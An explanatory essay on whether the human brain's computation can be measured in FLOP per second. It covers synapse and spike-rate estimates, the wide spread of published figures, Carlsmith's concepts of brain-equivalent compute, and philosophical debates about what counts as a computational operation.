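# What it means to match the brain's computation, and whether FLOP per second can measure it

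## What is a FLOP per second, and why describe a brain with it?

Engineers rate the speed of a computer in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers have tried to estimate the human brain's speed in the same unit, mostly to find out how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Figures near 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros) turn up often, but the published estimates differ by much more than a factor of a trillion. But brains do no arithmetic on floating point numbers, so, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, any such figure involves a translation.

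A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a machine stores in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. Multiplying 6.02 × 10²³ by 1.5 is one FLOP. FLOPs are an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a rate. A machine that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs. "Compute" can loosely mean either. Because the numbers are large and uncertain, people who work on the question usually work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An estimate that is good to one order of magnitude may be up to ten times too high or too low.

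The difference between a total and a rate matters most in machine learning. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model on a great many examples. Inference runs the finished model. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label one picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. An estimate for the brain in FLOP/s is relevant to how much computation a finished system needs each second, but doesn't by itself give the total needed to produce one.

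### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons, and the standard count is 86 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced this figure to a study of only four male brains, from which the true average could be between 73 and 99 billion. He also cited a study of five female brains that suggests 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the female brains, still defended the standard figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). This disagreement hardly affects the calculation below, because the other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten.

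A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, raising or lowering that cell's voltage slightly. Neuroscientists call the expected size of this change the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, which is one way the brain learns. Neurons also influence each other in other ways, such as through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts, but the usual calculation leaves all of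 these out.

### The usual calculation

The estimate begins with the number of synapses. Most estimates give the average neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. Some counts are higher. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a study of small cubes of cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) that found nearly 30,000 per neuron. But most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, so the cortical average does not apply to the whole brain.

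The next quantity is the rate at which spikes arrive. A busy neuron can fire a hundred times a second or more, and several older estimates assumed a similar average. That average is almost certainly too high, and the best reason for thinking so is the amount of energy that spikes need. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated from glucose consumption that the human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, every minute. Most of that goes to processes that continue whether or not neurons fire. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain for pumping ions back after spikes, and each spike takes about 2.2 × 10⁹. That is enough for the 19 billion cortical neurons to fire an average of 0.16 times per second each. When Lennie changed several uncertain quantities at once to reduce the energy needed per spike, the answer rose only to 0.94. At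 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the entire brain normally does.

Carlsmith gives such metabolic evidence the most weight and takes 0.1 to 1 spike per second as the range, while allowing that 10 is possible if Lennie is wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. (Lennie's figure is for the cortex, and applying it to every synapse in the brain is a further assumption.) The multiplication is then short:

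- Low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation per spike = 10¹³ operations per second.
- High end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 operation per spike = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

People usually write the result as 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and in doing so they take two steps that no one has measured.

One way to count the brain's operations is to treat each spike arriving at a synapse as a single operation. A synapse that receives no spikes then adds nothing to the count. A program that instead updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second for the same brain.

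The other is to count that operation as one FLOP. If all that matters about the spike is that it shifts the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, then one addition captures it. Not everyone accepts that premise. Among the estimates that Carlsmith collects, Rahul Sarpeshkar's counts 40 FLOPs per spike to cover the way the receiving cell's response rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and an upper bound from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions within the dendrites. Using either figure changes the answer by more than all the uncertainty about the number of neurons does.

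### How far the published figures spread

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which collects other people's estimates, gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP per second. Both ends come from a table that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compiled for *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached the lowest figure by taking the computing needed to do the retina's work and scaling it up to the whole brain. The highest is from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who treated the states of microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, as bits that switch within nanoseconds.

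Neither end of the range is a very reliable limit. AI Impacts warns that some of the listed estimates do not look credible even on the surface, and that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The top estimate is also doubtful because Carlsmith records the same work by Tuszynski at 10²¹, ten million times lower.

Some of the figures in between are listed below. The original sources use different units, so the figures are best read as operations per second, with the kind of operation varying by source.

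| What the author counted or modelled | Source of the figure | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| The retina's work, scaled up to the brain | Merkle, in Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes arriving at synapses, one FLOP each | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁴ connections, 200 calculations a second each | Kurzweil, in Sandberg and Bostrom | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| A simulated network of spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ |
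| The electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²² |
| The same compartments with their metabolic chemistry | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ |
| Switching states of microtubules | Tuszynski, in Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁸ |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from disagreement about facts, which better measurements could reduce. Estimates that multiply synapses by a firing rate run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith found that they differ mainly in the synapse counts and rates they use. Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for every connection, compared with a firing rate of 1 per second or less, accounts for a factor of at least 200.

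They would do little for the rest, because the published figures estimate different things. Merkle's retina calculation estimates what a machine needs to do a job. The figure of 10²⁵ estimates what it takes to reproduce a brain's chemistry, whether or not the chemistry affects the job. Both could be correct for the same brain. A single table by Sandberg and Bostrom ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the level of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s at the level of single molecules. So an average of the published figures would be meaningless, and a midpoint would be no safer than either end of the range.

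Recent work tends to choose a value openly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures the computing capacity of whole civilisations in "brain-equivalents". It adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, because the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". It treats the brain-equivalent as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

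### Why this unit

The reasons for using FLOP/s come mostly from computing rather than from the study of brains. Scientific computing relies heavily on floating point arithmetic, and the Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard floating point problem. Earlier writers on the brain often used other units. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave his estimate in millions of instructions per second, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered a poor guide to performance on heavy numerical work.

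Then neural networks became the main approach in AI, and they mostly multiply and add. Developers plan a training run as a total number of FLOPs, and dividing that total by the speed of the available chips gives a rough idea of how long the run will take. Comparing a brain with a training run therefore requires a brain estimate that also counts FLOPs. Carlsmith chose FLOP/s mainly because a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, needed brain figures to estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. Carlsmith still calls the choice a key limitation, because memory and communication matter just as much to what a computer can do.

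The common unit makes it easy to compare chips with brains. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU, a current AI chip, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for dense arithmetic, which processes every entry of a matrix, including the zeros. The rating would be different in another number format. This is four times the high end of the synapse calculation and four hundred times the low end, so a single chip already outpaces a brain by that estimate. Matching the brain would take 250 such chips at full rated speed if we use the figure for a simulated spiking network, and 2.5 billion if we use the figure that includes metabolic chemistry.

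### Three quantities under one name

These comparisons involve three quantities that people often confuse. The first is the number of operations a brain performs, where an operation is an event in tissue. A common choice is the synaptic operation, in which one spike arrives at one synapse and changes the receiving neuron. Getting a total requires deciding which events to count, but it does not require a computer or a FLOP.

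Simulation cost is the FLOP/s needed to reproduce a system's internal activity at a chosen level of detail. The level has to come with the number, and nobody yet knows which level would be enough for a faithful copy of a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central, unresolved question. (They use "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and keep "simulation" for one that need only match the outputs. Everyday usage is looser and covers both.)

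Task-equivalent compute is the FLOP/s that enables a machine with suitable software to perform the tasks a human brain can. The machine's internal workings don't have to resemble the brain's.

The three quantities can differ enormously, even for mental arithmetic. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to add two ten-digit numbers in their head. By the usual calculation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ synaptic operations in that time. Simulating those ten seconds as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and simulating them molecule by molecule would take about 10⁴⁴. A computer that only has to produce the sum needs one FLOP. Brains are bad at adding long numbers, though, and the gap may be far narrower for seeing or holding a conversation. Task-equivalent compute for a whole brain has to be enough for whichever of its tasks needs the most.

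## What could "the brain's FLOP/s" refer to?

"The brain's FLOP/s" could refer to the lowest speed at which a computer with the best possible software could do everything a human brain can do. Nobody knows how to calculate that speed, and people may mean other things when they give a figure for the brain in FLOP/s. Carlsmith started the 2020 report expecting to find an agreed meaning, but came to doubt that there was one. In an appendix, he sorts the possible meanings into four families and says that none fully satisfies him. His estimates belong to two of these families.

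Carlsmith uses "task" to mean a relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, as well as the average referee would. Another is to get a perfect score, within six hours, on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. It doesn't matter how a system gets from the paper to the review, or whether it is conscious. Carlsmith wanted to find a speed at which a machine could perform any task that a typical brain can. The speed doesn't have to be enough for one machine to have every person's talents at once.

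### Counting the bricks in a bridge

Carlsmith's report uses an analogy to explain how far the brain can help us estimate the computation a task needs. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If there is already a brick bridge across it, you can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better engineer could have managed with 20,000.

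If the old bridge is steel, there are no bricks to count. You could still work out how many bricks would do the job of each girder and add them up, which would again give you a number that is enough. But the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge is ambiguous. It could mean the fewest bricks that would carry the same traffic, the number in a brick copy of the steel design, or the number that a local builder would end up using. These are all reasonable interpretations, and they give different answers.

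Like the steel bridge, a brain is a single working design, so the most we can hope to learn by studying it is that some number of FLOP/s is enough. Showing that a number is *required* is much harder, because it means ruling out every design that uses fewer, including those nobody has thought of. A low estimate and a high one need not conflict, since if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, then so is 10¹⁸.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected the brain to use not much more computation than the minimum needed for its tasks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he reasoned from the huge variety of tasks the brain can do with a huge variety of inputs. For at least one of them, he thought, the brain's method probably uses a substantial share of its resources and comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best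 possible method. If so, no machine could do that task with vastly less computation than the brain uses, and the minimum for all the tasks together couldn't be vastly lower either. Christiano compared the brain to a 1960s computer, which probably ran many close-to-optimal algorithms, such as those for sorting. Carlsmith mentions the claim without investigating it.

### Four families of concept

**Task performance alone.** "The brain's FLOP/s" could mean the fewest FLOP/s any machine would need to do the brain's tasks, by any method. This is the lowest possible task-equivalent compute. Carlsmith finds some support for the idea that Moravec and Kurzweil meant this, though he isn't sure. The minimum depends on how efficient algorithms can ever become, and brains and current AI systems are only indirect evidence about that. He compares the question to asking how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens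 would need. Even a correct answer would be little help in predicting AI, because we could know that aliens can do the tasks with existing chips and still not know when people will.

**Task performance plus likeness to the brain.** We can exclude the aliens' machines by requiring the machine to work somewhat as a brain does. For example, "the brain's FLOP/s" could mean the fewest FLOP/s needed by a simulation of the brain that also does the brain's tasks. But we would have to specify how close the likeness must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and then do everything inside each half as efficiently as possible, however unlike neurons that was. If such a program counts as a simulation, the requirement doesn't exclude the aliens' machines after all.

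"Reasonably brain-like" is too vague to draw the line. Carlsmith compares it to asking whether birds are reasonably plane-like. A list of required features would be more precise. For example, the model might need neuron-like units, the brain's wiring and all-or-nothing spikes, but not individual ion channels. But we'd need a reason to choose that list over another. Nick Beckstead, who guided the project, suggested a more general rule that every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step between states must mirror a change in the brain. This excludes the trick with the hemispheres. However, it doesn't specify how accurate the correspondence must be or which operations count as single steps, and it doesn't constrain what happens within a step. We also can't appeal to "the brain's own algorithm" if the philosopher Rosa Cao is right that no one description of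 the brain's computations is privileged (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*).

**Task performance plus findability.** Forecasters mostly want to know about systems that somebody will manage to build. One concept of this kind, and Carlsmith's favourite in this family, is the FLOP/s that the first human-made systems to do these tasks will use. Others are the FLOP/s of whatever system a particular training procedure would produce, or of one designed by an engineer "as good as evolution". These concepts are more useful for prediction than the others, but estimating them requires knowing what various kinds of research and training would lead to, and studying the brain won't tell you much about that.

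The forecast for which Carlsmith did his work ran into this difficulty. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra started from several intuitively appealing guesses about how much computation artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, would need. One guess was that it would need about as much computing capacity as a brain. To apply this to systems people could build, Cotra had to estimate how far human designs lag behind nature's, and chose about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 300, give or take a factor of ten.

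Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays commenter David Schneider-Joseph's objection that Cotra based the factor on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which had little to do with the state of machine learning algorithms in 2020. If he is right, the factor measured human engineering in general and left the findability question about AI mostly unanswered.

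**Other analogies with computers.** We rate computers in operations per second and could rate brains the same way, but the result would depend on what we count as an operation. For example, far more ion channels open and close each second than spikes arrive at synapses, so anyone who counts the spikes has to explain why, and say how many FLOPs it takes to replace each one.

Some people may be asking literally how many additions and multiplications brain tissue carries out. A spike that slightly raises a neuron's voltage could perhaps count as an addition. But other processes don't correspond to any single arithmetic operation, and a computer would need several FLOPs to capture each of them. Once we include those FLOPs, we are estimating how many a model of the brain would need, and we again have to ask how brain-like the model must be.

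### One FLOP per FLOP

Christiano also suggested testing such concepts on a computer whose speed we already know. Carlsmith uses the V100, an NVIDIA chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If a concept is supposed to give the FLOP/s of a device, it should give 10¹⁴ for a V100. If it gives some other number, it is hard to see why we should believe the number it gives for a brain.

Most of the concepts fail this test because they give a figure that is too low or too high. Suppose a V100 is running a badly written program at full speed. A better program might do the same job with a thousandth of the computation, so "task performance alone" gives 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Requiring likeness to the chip down to its transistors gives far more than 10¹⁴. Requiring likeness only to its overall architecture could give too low a figure, because a program can match the architecture and still skip the chip's wasted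 steps. Carlsmith thinks Beckstead's rule might be made to work, but he worries that it would require a very accurate emulation and so give too high a figure. Findability gives a figure that depends on who builds the first system to do the V100's job, and there is no reason to expect it to be 10¹⁴.

If you only want to know whether some machine could do the brain's work, it doesn't matter if a concept fails, and 10¹¹ is the right answer for the badly written program. The failure matters a great deal if you want to say that the brain "runs at" so many FLOP/s, as a chip does.

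### What could a brain be programmed to do?

Carlsmith considers one more analogy with computers, which he calls promising but somewhat difficult to think about. Suppose you want to rate an unfamiliar computer in FLOP/s, but its operations are nothing like FLOPs and you don't know whether its programmer was any good. You could ask how many FLOP/s an ordinary computer would need to be able to do any of the useful tasks that an ideal programmer could make this one do. The tasks it is doing now are a poor guide, since its programmer may have wasted most of its power.

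In symbols, let P be the set of tasks that someone could program the device to perform. For each task T in P, let m(T) be the fewest FLOP/s with which an ordinary computer could do it. Then

capacity of the device = the largest value of m(T) for any task T in P.

For a V100, this gives the right answer. However good the programmers are, they can't get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of the chip, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough for any task it can do. Presumably some tasks keep the whole chip busy even with the best program, so the largest m(T) is 10¹⁴. The badly written program is no longer a problem, because P includes all the harder tasks the chip could have been doing instead. The one restriction is that the programmers must use the chip's mechanisms as its designers intended, and not, say, exploit some quirk of the silicon.

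The definition also matches why people usually ask about a computer's speed. They want to know whether the machine can do a particular job, such as one that requires 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

To apply the definition to a brain, we have to say what counts as programming one. We could allow only ordinary teaching, such as talking, reading and practice. P would then contain whatever a person could learn to do with unlimited time and perfect teachers. But this might be more a measure of how well brains learn than of how much they can compute. For instance, perhaps no amount of teaching would make people much better at long sums, even if the same neurons could do far more with different connections.

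The other option is to imagine a programmer setting the brain's physical variables directly, for instance by giving every synapse whatever strength suits the task. This requires limits on which variables the programmer may change and by how much. With no limits, the programmer could rebuild the tissue into a completely different device, and we'd be rating that device. Carlsmith wants to forbid this kind of rebuilding, along with any use of mechanisms that the brain doesn't already use to store or process information. He thinks it may be possible to state such a rule fairly precisely, but he didn't try.

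We can ask a chip's designers what they intended, but for a brain, the rule separating programming from rebuilding would depend on unsettled neuroscience. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that brains might learn by adjusting their ion channels as well as their synapses. If they do, resetting the ion channels counts as programming. Otherwise, it counts as rebuilding. Brains have many more ion channels than synapses, so the choice could make a big difference to P.

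Carlsmith thinks P would very likely include tasks much harder than anything people actually do. He doesn't see this as a problem, because a measure of capacity should reflect only the limits of the hardware. P also includes everything that brains do now, so this capacity can't be lower than the minimum for human tasks, and it might be much higher. That limits the number's usefulness, since a machine could fall well short of it and still do everything that people do. Carlsmith gives no estimate for this capacity.

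### Which numbers go with which concept

Carlsmith's main conclusions are only about task performance. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. Both figures are probable upper limits on the minimum FLOP/s needed, and both are consistent with a minimum of 10¹² or less. The probabilities express his own confidence. He is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that they weren't a representative sample and that the field has no consensus.

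The figure of 10¹⁵ lies in the middle of a range he gets by estimating what a model of the brain's signalling would need. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The usual calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ such arrivals a second, so the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He finds the reasons for going below this range stronger than those for going above it.

The figure of 10²¹ comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a perfectly efficient computer with the same power could perform only about 10²¹ FLOPs per second. This isn't a strict limit on M, because the brain's operations may be quite unlike ordinary FLOPs and might erase fewer bits. Carlsmith was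 more persuaded by the fact that neurons are far less efficient than this. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

Carlsmith gives more detailed probabilities for a different quantity, the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that does the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. This is one of the concepts that require similarity to the brain. The units and connections must do roughly what their counterparts do in the brain, which rules out a model that leaves them idle and does the tasks with a more efficient program. He admits that this condition is somewhat arbitrary and not very well specified.

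| FLOP/s for the neuron-by-neuron model | Probability | What might put the figure in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | about 15% | Neurons fire less often than he assumed, or one FLOP can stand for several spikes |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% | One FLOP per spike at a synapse, and simple models of when neurons fire |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% | Up to 100 times more, to cover learning and computation in the dendrites |
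| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% | Synapses that need updating every millisecond, or neurons as complex as large artificial networks |
| Above 10²¹ | about 5% | Physical arguments that turn out to be wrong, or processes that are cheap for tissue and very expensive in FLOPs |

Carlsmith puts the median for this model at around 10¹⁵, close to the number in his main conclusion, but the two estimates are of different quantities. The table gives a 45% chance that 10¹⁵ or less is enough for the neuron-by-neuron model, while the main conclusion is that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough for *some* machine. These are consistent because the neuron-by-neuron model has to meet an extra condition, so it needs at least M and may well need more. The chance that 10¹⁵ is enough for some machine must therefore be at least 45%, and can easily be above 50%.

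### What the estimates take for granted

When Carlsmith calls a number of FLOP/s "enough", he means enough with the right software, which includes any trained parameters and may be very hard to create. He also assumes that the machine has enough memory and fast enough internal communication to keep all of its FLOP/s in use without significant overhead, but not so much memory that it can just look up every answer in a giant table. So even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough in this sense, we can't conclude that a chip with that rating could do the job.

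Carlsmith's spike-based estimates also assume that the FLOP/s are sparse, meaning that adding zero or multiplying by zero doesn't count as a FLOP. This greatly lowers the estimates, because at 0.1 to 1 spike per second, only one synapse in 10,000 to one in 1,000 receives a spike in a given millisecond.

This assumption came up in a later argument about whether AGI could run on a single graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI needs. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative bound, and points out that an RTX 4090, a gaming card, reaches 8.3 × 10¹³. The bound is only about how much compute is enough, so it is compatible with the view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the essay discusses, that human-level AI needs ridiculously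 little compute. It is also compatible with the view that the first such systems will barely run on the world's largest clusters, because that view is about which systems people will find first.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second, but objected that these operations are highly sparse, while the card reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense matrices. This is a serious problem if the AGI has to process spikes one at a time, as the neuron-by-neuron model does, because the card would run far below its rating. If any method is allowed, a programmer can choose one that suits the card. But the spike count is evidence about the brain's method, and we would need some other reason to think that 10¹⁴ dense FLOP/s is enough for a different one.

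## Is the number of operations a fact about the brain or about a description of it?

The number of operations is partly a fact about the brain and partly a fact about a description of it. Once we have said which events to count as operations, the number that happen in a brain each second is a fact about the brain, even if nobody can measure it yet. But we have to choose which events to count, and we can't do that from measurements alone. Carlsmith defines an operation as a step from inputs to outputs that someone treats as basic for the purpose of some analysis. Treating a step as basic means ignoring any smaller steps it consists of. Even a FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, but engineers count it as one operation because they want to know how much arithmetic a machine can do.

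A spike arriving at a synapse is a good basic step if we want to know how neurons influence each other. Someone who wants to know how the receiving membrane works would instead count the openings of ion channels, which are far more numerous. Each channel responds to a voltage or a chemical, so its opening is also a step from input to output. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted at the level of proteins and, according to Carlsmith, got 10²¹ calculations per second, a million times the high end of the usual calculation. Thagard and the people who count spikes could all be correct, because they are counting different steps.

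The choice comes up even within a single model. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist, built SPAUN, which simulates six and a half million neurons and can recognise patterns and control movements. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* describes how his models typically handle a spike. The program multiplies it by the synaptic weight, passes it through a filter, and adds the result to the neuron's other inputs. We can count this as one synaptic operation, as three smaller ones, or as more if we include the steps inside the filter.

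### Several algorithms in one chip

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. The computational level is the task the system performs and why it performs it. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. If the brain has a single algorithm, we could count the steps of that algorithm as the brain's operations, and ignore ion channels if they turn out to belong only to the implementation level.

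Carlsmith doubts that this works even for a computer we understand completely. His example is the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, running the game *Donkey Kong*. When the game adds two eight-bit numbers, the programmer sees one instruction, but the chip's arithmetic unit performs eight one-bit additions. In a textbook design, each of those takes five logic gates, or forty gate operations in total, and each gate consists of several transistors. The FLOP count is zero, because the chip has no floating-point circuits.

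All of these descriptions are true. A programmer treats the one-bit adders as implementation, but someone designing the arithmetic unit treats them as part of the algorithm. So "the way the 6502 does it" doesn't specify a single algorithm or operation count. Choosing the lowest algorithmic level wouldn't settle the count for the brain, because nobody knows whether ion channels are above or below that level.

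Chips at least have levels that engineers deliberately keep apart. In her conversation with Open Philanthropy, Rosa Cao pointed out that digital computers are fast and reliable because most of their physical detail doesn't affect the computation. All that matters about a transistor's voltage is whether it is above or below a threshold, and designers try hard to protect it from disturbances. Cao thinks the brain has no such protection and uses its biochemistry to compute efficiently. If so, we can't assume there is a clear level at which the chemistry stops mattering.

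However, the brain might have one correct level of description that is hard to find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, which they could observe and manipulate freely. Carlsmith reports that the methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully describe the chip's hierarchy. So neuroscientists' failure to find one correct level in the brain is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

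Eliasmith shares Cao's view that no single description of the brain's computations is privileged. Cao says we can decide which details matter only after we specify what behaviour we want to reproduce, how much error we will accept, and in what circumstances. Eliasmith similarly says that a model of how the brain grows and maintains itself needs different details from one that performs a cognitive task.

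Once we specify a purpose, we can rule out some of the counts. Eliasmith thinks that neurons about as simple as SPAUN's, perhaps with some extra processing in the dendrites, could reproduce human cognitive performance if there were enough of them. If he is right, anyone interested only in performance can leave out the ion channels. But several models may still perform equally well and take different numbers of steps.

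### Does a rock compute too?

Some philosophers have gone much further and argued that we can find almost any computation in almost any object. Hilary Putnam offered a proof of this in 1988. It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines defined by a list of states and a rule for moving from each state to the next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof roughly like this:

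1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
3. Collect all the physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and call the whole collection A. Call the rest B.
4. The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

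The same method works for any automaton that takes no inputs and any object that never repeats a state. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim in less detail. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If Putnam and Searle are right, counting operations is pointless, because we could cut the rock's seven minutes into a quadrillion pieces as easily as into seven, and so give it any speed we like.

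Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels only record what the rock happened to do. For a system to implement an automaton, being in state A must reliably *cause* it to move to B, however it came to be in A. The rules must also hold for states that the system never entered on that occasion. The rock does not meet these conditions, because a passing cloud at 12:03 might have sent it into a physical state that belongs to neither collection.

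But Chalmers himself shows that these conditions are too easy to meet. If the rock has one part that steps reliably through a sequence, like a clock, and another that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial, it implements every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but one case is still a particular problem for counting operations. Suppose a simple machine outputs zero for any number, while a prime-tester works exhaustively through whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The prime-tester does far more work for the same output. But if the simple machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the prime-tester.

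Chalmers's solution is to require the right parts as well as the right states. The automaton's state now has many components, each corresponding to its own region of the physical system, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. A system could meet these conditions through labelling alone only if every part stored the previous states of all the parts. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers concedes that such a system would still satisfy his definition, and that the definition may be too strict for computers that move data around in memory. But it excludes ordinary rocks and walls.

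*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on that run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers had already allowed that Putnam's rock can match a trace. A matching trace can't be enough for counting operations, since we can divide it into as many steps as we like. A synaptic operation passes a stricter test, because the receiving neuron's voltage would have been different if the spike hadn't arrived.

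Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could rule out the wall as a computer. But he thought computation would still always depend on somebody's interpretation, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. We can count spikes without interpreting them as symbols, though. At most, Searle's argument would mean that we couldn't call the count a number of *computational* operations.

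Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose between descriptions of a system, but he holds that whether the chosen description is true is objective. He expects the brain to implement many automata, depending on which part we look at and in how much detail. His conditions therefore rule out the rock, but they don't determine whether we should count synaptic events or ion channels.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose biological or engineering function is to manipulate physical variables according to a rule. In *Physical Computation*, Piccinini (2018) adds that the variables needn't represent anything. A rock has no function, so it doesn't compute, however we label its states. A stomach doesn't compute either, because its function is digestion. The account also limits what we can count as an operation in the brain, because pumping ions to keep a cell alive is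 a different function from processing a signal. But biological functions exist at many scales. In a comment on Piccinini's *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Eric Thomson asked whether even simple enzymes might compute under this definition. If they do, we could count the brain's operations down to single molecules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a further test, which Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024. Every physical state that we label 0 must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the label does. Suppose we label the successive temperatures of a rock in the morning sun 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails because we can also tell from its temperature which 0 it has reached. A working chip can presumably pass both as a set of gates and as a machine that executes instructions, so even this test may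 allow more than one count of its operations.

### Does the brain compute in steps?

We can only count operations if they come in units, and it isn't clear that the brain's do. *Computation vs Information Processing* recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Alan Turing's formal notion of computation to characterise the brain's activities. They treated a neuron as a logical device that either fires or doesn't. If the brain is digital in this way, its operations are easy to count. With 86 billion neurons that each either fire or stay silent every millisecond, there would be about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second. In most of these the neuron would stay silent, and the usual calculation leaves those out.

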